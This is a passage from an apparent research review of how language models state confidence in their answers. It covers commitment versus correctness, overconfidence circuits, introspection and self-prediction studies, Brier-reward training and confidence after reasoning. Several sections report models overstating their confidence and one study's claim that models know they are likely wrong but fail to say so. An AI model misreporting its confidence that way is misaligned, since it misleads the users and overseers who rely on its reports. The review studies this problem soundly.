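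$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{summaries}} = 0.48 - 0.10 = 0.38$$

The six summaries together explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's ratings, and the activations explained another 38%. Gemma's ratings of the same answers in another run explained 40%, so noise in the ratings is not why the summaries explained so little.

This makes it unlikely that Gemma just reports the token probabilities of the answer it wrote. But the comparison is between six summaries of those probabilities and several thousand numbers. Cross-validation, which tests each prediction on answers left out of the fitting, guards against chance patterns, but it doesn't make the six summaries a full description of the first-order signal. Most of the answers were a few tokens long. If an answer is the single token "Canberra" with a probability of 0.55, five of the summaries equal its log-probability,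 –0.60, and the sixth, the variance, is zero. The summaries would be the same whether the remaining 0.45 went to "Sydney" or to other ways of saying Canberra. A readout of the answer distribution would distinguish these cases, so it would explain variation in confidence that the summaries miss, even if the model made no separate evaluation of its answer.

The activations are also part of the computation that produces the report, so they would predict it well whatever it was based on, including the topic of the question or how familiar a name looks. The swaps don't rule this out, because activations that encode an obscure topic would lower the rating of any answer they were swapped into.

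The additional variance did not make stated confidence more accurate either. The mean log-probability of the answer's tokens separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75, slightly better than the 0.71 for stated confidence. If the network evaluates its answers separately, that evaluation did not make stated confidence a better guide to correctness than the token log-probabilities.

Experiments on error detection give the second-order account better support. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had models verify their answers and then try to correct them. Stated confidence was a far better predictor than token probabilities of which errors the models would detect. Activations just after the answer improved the prediction further. These activations also predicted which errors a model could correct, which neither stated confidence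 nor any other behavioural measure did.

A readout of only the written answer's probability should not be able to do this, but a readout of the whole answer distribution might do part of it. If a model happened to write "Sydney" while giving Canberra a probability of 0.80, the distribution would show that the answer was probably wrong and would also contain the correction. Ruling this out would require a comparison with the answer distribution, estimated from many samples.

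### Answering, then committing or abstaining

Confidence also affects what models do. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 factual questions, first with four options and then with a fifth option to abstain. Steering Gemma 3 towards low confidence made it abstain more often. In all four models, stated confidence helped to predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for token probability, although it was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. It is therefore unclear what stated confidence tracks.

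*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) adapts a design from animal research. In the original experiments, a rat smells a mixture of two odours and goes left or right depending on which is stronger. It then either waits for a delayed reward or gives up and starts again. In the adapted version, a language model answers a question and rates its confidence in a separate prompt. Neither prompt mentions abstaining. In a later prompt, the model sees its answer and chooses whether to pass it on to a user or abstain.

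The same ratings can then serve to predict two things, and the difference is the gap between commitment and correctness:

$$\text{gap} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{commitment}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

Suppose a model gives six answers with confidences of 95, 90, 85, 70, 60 and 50, and those rated 95, 85 and 60 are right. It commits to the top four and abstains on the other two. Every answer it commits to has a higher confidence than every answer it withholds, so the AUROC for commitment is 1. The right answer has the higher confidence in six of the nine pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC for correctness is 0.67. The gap between the two AUROCs is 0.33.

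Kumaran tested eight model configurations, half of them reasoning models, on up to four sets of questions, with two wordings of the abstention prompt and two formats for confidence. Over 46 combinations, the average gap was 0.16 for stated confidence. For token probability, calibrated by temperature scaling, it was indistinguishable from zero. In the models that answered without reasoning, token probability also predicted correctness better, with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80, against 0.53 to 0.65 for the ten verbal confidence levels. The models abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones in every case, so their decisions were not arbitrary.

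### A threshold or a separate signal

A gap alone proves little. The model with six answers could be estimating correctness imperfectly and abstaining whenever the estimate is below 65%. Its estimate would then predict abstention better than correctness, because any graded signal predicts a decision based on it better than it predicts an outcome in the world.

Kumaran therefore removed from stated confidence everything that token probability could account for. A regression predicts each rating from the token probability of the chosen option, and the remainder is the difference between the actual and the predicted rating. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, Kumaran argues, the remainder should be noise and predict nothing. The same calculation in the other direction shows what token probability contains that stated confidence does not. These are the median AUROCs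 for the models that answered without reasoning:

| Signal | Predicting commitment | Predicting correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, with token probability removed | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Token probability, with stated confidence removed | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The rest of stated confidence still predicts commitment but predicts correctness no better than chance. Kumaran concludes that part of stated confidence reflects the model's readiness to commit and is independent of truth.

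The numbers could also have a less surprising explanation, which is that stated confidence is a poor estimate of correctness and the model acts on it. Suppose 100 answers all have a token probability of 0.7, and 70 are right. For some reason unrelated to correctness, perhaps because half of the answers contain familiar names, the model rates 50 answers at 80% and the other 50 at 60%. It commits to an answer if its estimate is above 70%. Stated confidence then perfectly predicts which answers the model commits to but doesn't help predict which are right, even though every rating is an estimate of correctness. Controlling for token probability changes nothing, because it is the same for every answer.

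The regression rules out noise that affects only the report, such as chance in which percentage is sampled. It can't distinguish readiness to commit from a persistent error in judging correctness that affects both the report and the decision. Kumaran partly allows for this by accepting that an estimate of correctness can be inaccurate and still count as confidence.

The prompts may also contribute to the gap. In the models without reasoning, the request for a rating and the request for a decision both begin with the question, the options and the model's earlier answer, so the network's computation over that shared text can influence both the rating and the decision. Token probability comes from the earlier prompt, in which the model had not yet answered.

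Reasoning models showed the gap in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of 0.16. Token probability is a poor measure of confidence for these models because the final answer often has a probability close to 1 by the end of a reasoning trace. For two of the question sets, Kumaran instead measured it after 95% of the trace. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did in four of the seven combinations where token probability was usable. It also kept a median of 87% of its power to predict abstention after what it shared with token probability and correctness was removed. But the models had the same trace in context when they rated an answer and when they decided whether to commit to it, so a persuasive trace could have affected both.

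### The decision before the question

Kumaran then examined the internal state of Gemma 4 31B just after its answer, before the model had read anything about abstaining. A probe trained on this state to predict whether the model would later abstain reached an AUROC of 0.94, while one trained to predict whether the answer was right reached only 0.66. Stated confidence in both formats, combined with token probability, predicted correctness about as well as the probe did, but reached only about 0.82 on the decision to abstain. The internal state therefore contains information about the coming decision that is missing from the usual confidence signals.

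Part of the difference between 0.94 and 0.66 is expected. The decision depends only on the network and its prompt, so the internal state can in principle determine it completely. Whether an answer is right also depends on facts the model may never have learned, and no probe can find those in the network.

At the end of the question, the probes reached only 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness. Kumaran infers that the decision signal mostly arises once the model has an answer to evaluate. But the model hasn't read the answer options at that point either, so reading them may account for some of the rise.

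The two probes relied on nearly unrelated features of the internal state. Each probe corresponds to a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the cosine between the two directions was –0.01, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. A cosine this close to zero is limited evidence that the features are unrelated, because two random directions in a 4,000-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.016 above or below zero.

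Steering gave firmer evidence. Kumaran derived one pattern from the difference between high and low stated confidence and another from the difference between high and low token probability, then removed from each the part it shared with the other. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence with the remaining stated-confidence pattern still made it abstain more. In Gemma 3, the patterns were too similar to separate this way, with a cosine of about 0.80 in the layer that best predicted abstention. Much of the internal difference between high and low stated confidence therefore coincides with the difference between high and low token probability, even in the model that supplied most of the evidence for a second-order account.

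### How stated confidence becomes inflated

Even if there is a separate evaluation, models still overstate their confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give nearly the maximum more than 90% of the time.

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of two 3-billion-parameter models responsible for overconfidence. They took wrong answers that a model had rated highly, replaced each with the right answer, and asked for a new rating. Surprisingly, the right answer made the rating fall sharply in many cases. Comparing the network's activity before and after the replacement showed which components had raised the original rating.

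Most of these components were in the middle and later layers, and they were largely the same across different sets of questions. Of more than 500,000 connections between components, 3,000 were enough to reproduce most of the preference for high numbers over low ones. Removing those connections eliminated 74 to 79% of that preference.

The researchers then checked whether the components respond to truth. To the question of what Henry Feilden's occupation was, one model had answered "architect", but he was a politician. Zhao and colleagues tried four kinds of replacement on such answers and measured the fall in the preference for high numbers, on the scale of the network's logits:

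| Replacement for "architect" | Fall in preference for high confidence |
|---|---|
| "politician" (right) | 8.50 |
| "political leader" (right, reworded) | 8.24 |
| "priest" (wrong but plausible) | 7.71 |
| "board game" (unrelated) | 8.68 |

All four replacements for the model's own answer, "architect", lowered its confidence by about the same amount. The components evidently respond to whether the answer is the model's own, and hardly at all to whether it is true. A first-order account would predict something close to this, because the model would have given each replacement a lower probability than "architect". The pattern also resembles a readiness to commit to an answer.

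The result applies only to the cases Zhao and colleagues selected, in which the right answer sharply lowered confidence. In other cases the right answer raised confidence, and the ten most important components were entirely different. So these small models also had some components that gave true answers higher confidence, at least on questions they knew something about.

On one set of factual questions, replacing the activity of ten of the inflating components with an average lowered the Llama model's ECE from 0.570 to 0.018. Steering those components moderately gave a higher ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146, against 0.161 for full replacement). The Brier score also measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so full replacement apparently removed some useful information along with the inflation.

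A model's internal state can hold better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained probes on three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In a Qwen base model, scores from a probe that read the internal state before the answer correlated at 0.80 with how often the model would get a question right. The direction that tracked stated confidence was almost unrelated to the one that tracked accuracy. Steering a Mistral model along its confidence direction moved its average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 23% to 99%. When Miao and Ungar steered stated confidence to match the probe's estimate of accuracy, calibration error fell by a factor of four to seven.

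They take this to mean that models know when they are likely to be wrong but fail to report it. However, the probe was trained to predict accuracy using the answer key, which the model doesn't have. The probe shows that the model's internal state contains features that correlate with being right, such as signs of an easy topic. It doesn't show whether the model itself uses those features as a sign of being right.

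### Evaluation or learned pattern

A separate evaluation may itself consist of learned patterns. If a network had learned that questions about minor award winners usually get wrong answers, it could lower its rating for all of them. That rating could appear just after the answer and respond to steering, as Gemma's did, even if it didn't depend on the particular answer.

A language model's stated confidence may reflect a sense of difficulty that it shares with other models. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 frontier models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they said no, which is consistent with a shared sense of difficulty. The models gave these judgements before answering, so the result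 doesn't directly apply to evaluations made after answering.

A different possibility is that models evaluate an answer by how firmly they hold it. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. On questions unlike those in training, the predictions tracked the concentration of the answer distribution more closely than accuracy. They measured concentration as

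$$1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the distribution over the $M$ options. A model that gives 97% to one wrong option out of four and 1% to each of the others has a concentration of 0.88 but an accuracy of only 0.01. Yax and colleagues argue that a model has no access to the truth, only to its own beliefs, and that errors it makes consistently may be impossible to detect from the inside. They suggest that the commitment Kumaran measured may be a similar kind of agreement with oneself.

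That would bring stated confidence back towards the distributional interpretation, but it can't be the whole explanation. When models answer multiple-choice questions without reasoning, the token probability of the chosen option largely determines how concentrated the distribution is. Yet stated confidence still predicted commitment after Kumaran removed the linear effect of token probability. The suggestion is harder to dismiss for reasoning models, because their token probability is a poor indicator of how often they would reach the same answer again.

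A readiness to commit fits neither interpretation neatly. It is not a statistic of the answer distribution, although a model could have learned it from another kind of distribution. Kumaran suggests that post-training may reward caution and abstention regardless of correctness, in which case the signal would reflect which replies earned reward. But post-training may not have created the whole mechanism, since steering patterns that Miao and Ungar took from base models also shifted the stated confidence of the tuned versions. A model could also reach a readiness to commit by reasoning, but some of the considerations it weighs, such as the harm a mistake would do, might have nothing to do with whether the answer is true.

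Varying the stakes would help to separate a model's belief that an answer is correct from its willingness to be held to that answer. The model could rate its confidence in the same answer once for a pub quiz and once for a patient's prescription, with the same evidence in both prompts. An estimate of correctness should stay the same, even if it is badly wrong. A lower percentage for the prescription would at least partly reflect the model's willingness to be held to the answer.

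## Whether calibrated confidence requires self-knowledge

Suppose a model says it is 60% confident in its answer to a chemistry question, and it gets similar questions right 60% of the time. It may have found a weak point in its answer, or it may only have learned that models get about 60% of such questions right. The second case is like a teacher who has marked a class's homework all year and can predict which exercises a pupil will fail without access to the pupil's thoughts.

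Anyone who has seen enough of a model's right and wrong answers could learn which kinds of question it gets wrong. Privileged self-knowledge would be information about its own correctness that the model can use but an observer with the same record can't. If outsiders predict a model's mistakes as well as the model does, then calibrated confidence doesn't require privileged self-knowledge.

### Predicting another model's mistakes

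In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether answers to MMLU exam questions were right. Each model learned to do this for its own answers and the other model's, using about 10,000 graded examples. In one version the predictor was given the question and the answer, and in another only the question. Accuracy is the share of these predictions that were correct.

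| Predictor and target | Accuracy, answer shown | AUROC, answer shown | Accuracy, answer hidden | AUROC, answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama predicts Llama | 80.7% | 0.788 | 77.6% | 0.747 |
| Qwen predicts Llama | 84.4% | 0.875 | 78.2% | 0.753 |
| Qwen predicts Qwen | 84.6% | 0.838 | 83.1% | 0.763 |
| Llama predicts Qwen | 84.4% | 0.784 | 82.8% | 0.732 |

With the answers shown, Qwen predicted Llama's mistakes clearly better than Llama did. This may be because Qwen is better at the exam itself, getting 83.5% right to Llama's 78.3%. A model that can identify Canberra as Australia's capital can mark "Sydney" wrong without any information about the model that wrote it. Xiao and colleagues give the same explanation, so they also ran the test with the answers hidden. The two models then predicted Llama's mistakes about equally well.

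The accuracy figures for hidden answers are uninformative, because a predictor that always said "right" would score about 78% on Llama and 83% on Qwen. AUROC is a better guide. Even there, a stronger model may be a better judge of which questions are hard, and this could mask some self-knowledge in the weaker one. Comparing both directions helps to separate the two effects. General strength would help Qwen on both sets of answers, while self-knowledge would help each model only on its own. The average self-advantage is therefore

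$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.763 - 0.732) + (0.747 - 0.753)\bigr] \approx 0.013$$

The same calculation for two pairs of smaller models in the study gives 0.009 and 0.005. With about 3,500 test questions, differences this small could be due to chance. If they are real, self-knowledge adds only about 0.01 to AUROC.

Xiao and colleagues then trained a single small model, Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models. Its ECE was 0.023 for Llama3.1-8B's answers and 0.029 for Gemma3-27B's. Rescaling its confidences with a small share of the data reduced these to 0.020 and 0.016. The predictor was better at predicting Qwen3-8B's answers than a copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on its own record (AUROC 0.867 against 0.835), although it was trained on more examples. It was also well calibrated on Phi-3-mini, whose record was not in its training data. In a version that showed the predictor only the chosen answer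 letter, leaving out the name of the model that had answered lowered AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847. Most of what the predictor had learned evidently applied to language models in general.

A predictor can be calibrated about a model without access to that model's internal state, so calibrated confidence doesn't show that a model examined itself. The predictor can still benefit from seeing the model's answers. Qwen's AUROC rose from 0.753 to 0.875 when it saw Llama's answers. The reasoning interpretation requires a model to evaluate its own answer, which it could do in the same way it would evaluate anyone else's.

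### Knowing one's answers and knowing whether they are right

A model might know exactly how it will answer a question and still have no idea whether the answer is right. If $a^*$ is the right answer to question $x$, the chance that a sampled answer is right is

$$P(\text{right} \mid x) = \pi(a^* \mid x)$$

In the invented example of Australia's capital, $\pi$ is 0.80 for Canberra and 0.18 for Sydney. A model with access to its own answer distribution could read both numbers, but it would also need information about which city is the capital to identify which number is its chance of being right. It could treat its most probable answer as correct, but then it would give high confidence to a firm misconception.

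Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether models know their own answers. They asked questions such as "What would be the second character of your output?" about a prompt the model had not answered. They trained one model to answer such questions about itself and a second model to answer them about the first, using the same data. On new kinds of prompt, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. More training data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%.

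The trained models also predicted how often they would give each answer. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second character 70% of the time. On a task with animal names, training Llama on its own answers reduced its average prediction error from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. A model trained to predict another model only reached 21.3. This is surprising because the training examples contained only each model's most likely answer and no frequencies.

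Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, working out internally what they would answer and then reading off the second character. This doesn't involve judging whether an answer is true, and neither does the prediction of its own answers that the loss argument requires of a calibrated base model. Binder and colleagues point out that a model can easily compute a property of its own answer but has no direct access to the truth. The models' advantage in predicting themselves also had limits. Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change its answer when challenged (74.5% against 76.5%), and models could not predict features of long replies, such as the main character of a story.

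Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model may predict itself better than a very different model does simply because the two differ. A fairer comparison would be with a nearly identical model, such as a copy trained from a different random starting point. They tested 21 open models without giving them any special training. For pairs of sentences that differed in one grammatical feature, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the two sentences with its reply when asked which was better English. If models introspect, a model's replies should match its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model, but they did not. The more similar two models were, the better one's replies matched the other's probabilities, and being the same model did not improve the match further.

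The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because Binder and colleagues found that models had almost no ability to predict themselves before training. Their models also adjusted when their behaviour changed. After further training changed GPT-4o's answers, it predicted its new answers with 35.4% accuracy and its old ones with 21.7%, although that training included no self-prediction. Similarity between models doesn't explain this result well on its own.

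Later experiments have had mixed results. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), small Qwen and Llama models trained on each other's behaviour predicted that behaviour as well as models trained on their own. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations helped to predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that twelve models from six companies described themselves in generic terms, and that the more capable models were no more specific.

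Researchers also disagree about what a self-advantage would mean. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes it to a model's access to its own learned abstractions, but doesn't take it as proof that the model is aware of its own processing. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, further require the model to represent something about its own states, such as "I produced this answer by guessing". A model that only simulates its own answer doesn't meet this requirement.

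Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' internal states. Simple classifiers that saw only the input text predicted the labels just as well. When Singh and colleagues broke the link between the labels and the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. Internal signals of confidence could likewise reflect only the wording of the question.

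### A small advantage on facts

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether a model's internal state carries information about its own correctness that other models' states lack. They trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly from its internal state just after it had read the question. Classifiers that used another model's internal state usually did about as well on complete test sets. But the models were either both right or both wrong on 75 to 80% of the questions, so evidence that Gemma would answer correctly was also evidence that Llama would.

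Ashuach and colleagues therefore examined only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The model's own state now had a consistent advantage on factual questions but not on mathematics. A plausible reason is that which facts a model memorises depends on its training text, while mathematics problems are about equally difficult for every model.

The advantage was small, between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC on trivia in an analysis that included a fourth, larger model. The reported figures imply that even the classifiers that read a model's own state reached only about 0.5 to 0.6 on these questions, close to chance. The selection of questions also favours these classifiers, because a classifier that has learned to treat Gemma's success as a sign of Llama's will be misled on the questions where only one of them succeeds. Even so, the result fits the small model-specific difference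 that Kadavath and colleagues found. Models probably have some private information about which facts they have learned, but it contributes little to their calibration on ordinary questions.

### The Brier reward

Developers can also train models directly to state accurate confidence. One method rewards a confidence $c$ with $2c - c^2$ if the answer is right and $-c^2$ if it is wrong. This is one point for a right answer, minus the squared error that the Brier score measures. If the answer has a chance $q$ of being right, the average reward is

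$$q(2c - c^2) - (1-q)c^2 = q^2 - (c-q)^2$$

The last term is zero when $c = q$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model gets the highest average reward by reporting the true probability. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.49 for stating 70%, 0.43 for 95% and 0.40 for 100%. A simpler reward of $c$ for a right answer and $-c$ for a wrong one would average $c(2q-1)$, which would push the model towards 100% whenever $q$ is above one half.

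But the "true probability" depends on which differences between answers the model can detect. Suppose half of a model's problems are additions, which it gets right 90% of the time, and half are multiplications, which it gets right 40% of the time. Suppose it could also learn to sort its multiplication answers into two equal groups, one 70% right and the other 10% right.

| Basis for the confidence | Stated confidence | ECE | Average reward |
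|---|---|---|---|
| Overall record | 65% for every answer | 0 | 0.42 |
| Type of question | 90% for additions, 40% for multiplications | 0 | 0.49 |
| Differences between individual answers | 90% for additions, 70% or 10% for multiplications | 0 | 0.53 |

In each row, the confidence is perfectly calibrated. A model that can't detect its own errors maximises its reward by reporting, for each type of question, how often it gets that type right. Distinguishing more finely between right and wrong answers improves the reward, as it does cross-entropy, whether the model does so by checking the multiplication or by noticing that the numbers are long.

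### Training models to state their confidence

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, described their work as the first demonstration of a language model stating calibrated confidence in its own answers. They pointed out that a model could become calibrated by imitating a calibrated person, without sharing that person's beliefs. They therefore tested GPT-3 on arithmetic, where its strengths and weaknesses differed from people's and copying human expressions of confidence would not have made it calibrated.

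Lin and colleagues used base rates as training labels. Each example paired a question and GPT-3's answer with the share of questions of that type that GPT-3 got right. They acknowledge that even "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low label, because GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong. So the training could rule out that the model was imitating people, but not that it had learned how often GPT-3 gets each type of question right.

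Lin and colleagues trained a model on addition and subtraction and then tested it on other problems. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.220, against 0.341 for a constant confidence chosen on the training set. On multiplication and division it did no better than the constant (0.155 against 0.153). They also compared a GPT-3 model with a regression that used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. The regression was clearly worse on multiplication and division, but on questions with several answers the two Brier scores were almost the same (0.297 for the regression and 0.290 for GPT-3). GPT-3 had therefore learned more than these three features, though it might have learned better signs of difficulty rather than how to check its answers.

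Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model on factual questions with the Brier reward. Expected calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy stayed at about 35%. Stating 36% for every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.230, so the model had partly learned to separate right answers from wrong ones. Its internal representations changed little, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the training taught the model to make better use of a signal it already had.

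The same reward doesn't always improve discrimination. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), training Qwen3-8B with it on mathematics lowered ECE but did not raise AUROC. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

They traced this to the way reinforcement learning works. A model learns only from confidences it actually states, and before training fewer than 5% of its stated confidences were below 50%. If $\pi_i$ is the probability of stating value $i$, $u_i$ the average reward for it and $J$ the average reward overall, the push on the value's logit $\eta_i$ is

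$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model outputs "95%" as its confidence in 99 of 100 cases and "30%" in the other. Training then pushes the model towards "30%" about 25 times more weakly than if it used both values equally often, even though "30%" gets a much higher reward.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a stage of training on examples before the reinforcement learning. Each answer's target confidence was halfway between the model's success rate on the question and 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong. If the model gets a question right 40% of the time, the target is 0.7 for right answers and 0.2 for wrong ones, so the average across its answers is still 0.4. Unlike the labels Lin and colleagues used, these targets require the model to distinguish between answers to the same question. This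 stage improved both calibration and discrimination with all five reinforcement learning methods they tried.

Li, He and colleagues, in *From Sampling to Cognition*, trained confidence towards a model's own answer distribution, using ten sampled answers per question. If all ten were the same wrong answer, the target confidence was 0.25, and if they were ten different wrong answers, it was 0. The training therefore rewarded higher confidence in wrong answers that the model gave consistently. Even so, it gave Llama-3-8B a lower ECE (7.5%) than training towards its success rate alone (10.2%). This suggests that models may more easily learn how consistent their answers are than how often they are right.

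Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EPICAR*, trained models on their own right and wrong solutions to say whether each was correct. In Qwen-3-8B, AUROC rose from 0.727 to 0.797 and ECE fell from 0.196 to 0.131. The 1.7-billion-parameter version became better at recognising its mistakes, with AUROC rising from 0.408 to 0.637, but its calibration worsened, with ECE nearly tripling to 0.297.

### Self-checking that nobody trained

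In one experiment, training on confidence alone changed how a model worked on problems. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, trained small models on school mathematics with a loss that covered only the stated percentage, not the reasoning or the answer. The target percentage was the share of ten sampled answers that were right. After training, Llama 3.2 3B checked its work in 20% of its outputs, up from under 1.5%, with phrases such as "let me double-check". The checks were concentrated in answers to which it then gave low confidence. The AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.51 to 0.81, and its accuracy on a harder set of problems rose from 41% to 57%.

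This is the best sign in these training studies that learning to state confidence can lead a model to examine its answers. The label was the same for right and wrong answers to a question, so the training did not directly reward catching a mistake. When the researchers assigned labels at random, the outputs lost about four fifths of their extra length, so accurate labels evidently contributed to that length. But hard questions could cause both the checking and the low confidence. To show that the checks affect confidence, researchers would have to remove or alter them and see whether the stated percentage changes.

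The random labels also show that a lower ECE can be weak evidence of self-knowledge. Training on them still cut ECE roughly in half, to about 0.11. Random labels contain no information about which answers are right, so much of the improvement probably came from the model no longer stating very high confidence all the time.

### Telling the explanations apart

Calibration can come from a record of question types, from knowledge of one's own answer distribution or from an evaluation of the answer. The three make different predictions when researchers vary the answer or the subject:

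| Test | Record of question types | Own answer distribution | Evaluation of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare a right and a wrong answer to the same question | Same confidence | Higher for the more frequent answer | Higher for the right answer |
| Replace the model's wrong answer with the right one | No change | Confidence falls | Confidence rises |
| Move to a subject absent from the confidence training | Confidence stays near the old record | Confidence follows the model's agreement with itself | Confidence still separates answers if the model knows the subject |

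Comparing a model's answers to the same question rules out question difficulty as the reason its confidence tracks correctness. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a model's internal states early in its reasoning. Once question difficulty was accounted for, the states added little to predictions across questions, but they could still separate right from wrong attempts at the same question. A record of how well the model does on each type of question can't separate those attempts. A tendency to favour the more frequent answer might, so the comparison also needs questions on which the model's most frequent answer is wrong.

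Calibration that carries over to unfamiliar subjects is not decisive evidence of self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues argue that it is evidence of introspection when the questions are very different, because signs of difficulty in one subject are unlikely to work in another. But the general predictor that Xiao and colleagues trained on exam questions partly carried over to trivia. Its ECE rose to 0.105, while its AUROC of 0.896 matched that of a predictor trained on trivia. An outside observer can therefore generalise too, so the test should compare the model with one. Researchers could train two copies of a model on different halves of an invented encyclopedia. The halves would be equally difficult and the copies nearly identical, so if each copy were more confident about its own half, only what it had learned could explain the difference.

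Altering a model's answer is the most direct way to test whether its confidence comes from evaluating that answer. The replacement has to match the original in style, because Xiao and colleagues found that an answer's phrasing also helps predict whether it is right. When Zhao and colleagues replaced answers in two small models, some results were consistent with the model recognizing its own answer and others with it evaluating the answer, so even a single small model may use different methods on different questions.

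## How reasoning before the answer changes confidence

When a model writes a reasoning trace first, its answer depends on which trace it happens to write. The probability of an answer is then an average over all the traces the model could produce:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = \sum_{\text{traces}} p(\text{trace} \mid \text{question}) \times p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, \text{trace})$$

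Suppose a model writes ten traces for one question, and six end in A and four in B. At the end of each trace, the model gives 99% to the answer it has just argued for and 1% to the other. Averaged over the traces, its probability for A is $0.6 \times 0.99 + 0.4 \times 0.01 = 0.598$, close to the 60% of traces that end in A. Someone who sees only one trace sees 99% confidence in its answer, even if that answer is B. This 99% is the probability that the model will write the answer its trace supports, and it doesn't show how often other traces would support the same answer.

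Token probability after a reasoning trace can therefore be a poor guide to correctness. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, keeping each model's parameters the same. In the 8-billion-parameter model, answers with higher token probability were more likely to be correct with reasoning off but more likely to be wrong with reasoning on.

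Sampling agreement avoids this problem, but it makes an error look reliable when a model repeats the same wrong answer. Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem are identical. If a model gives four wrong answers and three of them match, three of the six possible pairs match, so the chance is 0.5. On a set of competition mathematics problems, reasoning raised this figure from 0.38 to 0.51 in the smaller model, and it rose in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. It also rose when the comparison was limited to problems on which both modes made at least two errors, in all nine combinations with enough such problems. The increase therefore isn't explained by the reasoning mode's errors falling on harder problems. Errors were rarer with reasoning, however, and the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%.

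### Confidence before and after reasoning

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, define two kinds of confidence for a model that reasons:

$$p_{\text{before}} = P(\text{right} \mid \text{question}) \qquad p_{\text{after}} = P(\text{right} \mid \text{question}, \text{trace}, \text{answer})$$

Confidence before reasoning is the chance that the model will solve the problem, taken across all the traces it might write. Confidence after reasoning is the chance that the answer it reached is right. Averaged over all traces, confidence after reasoning must equal confidence before it. If A is the right answer in the example, the model solves the problem 60% of the time, so accurate confidences after reasoning must average 60%. A model that reports 99% after every trace is overconfident by 39 percentage points.

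Suppose half of a model's reasoning traces for a problem contain a successful check and are right 90% of the time, while the other half are right 30% of the time. Reporting 60% after every trace would match the average accuracy but ignore the information in the trace, and would give a Brier score of 0.24. Reporting 90% or 30%, depending on whether the trace contains a successful check, lowers the score to 0.15. The difference of 0.09 is the grouping loss from treating all attempts at the problem alike, and the model can remove it by using the trace.

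Finlay and colleagues trained two models to state one confidence before reasoning and another after answering. The first was trained to match the share of the model's sampled attempts at the problem that were right, and the second to match whether this attempt was right (1) or wrong (0). On mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's confidence after reasoning had an expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) of 0.028, compared with 0.059 for the best method with a single confidence. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the difference was negligible (0.022 compared with 0.023). Swapping the two targets raised ECE for both models on all three sets of unfamiliar questions, but slightly lowered the smaller model's ECE on the mathematics problems.

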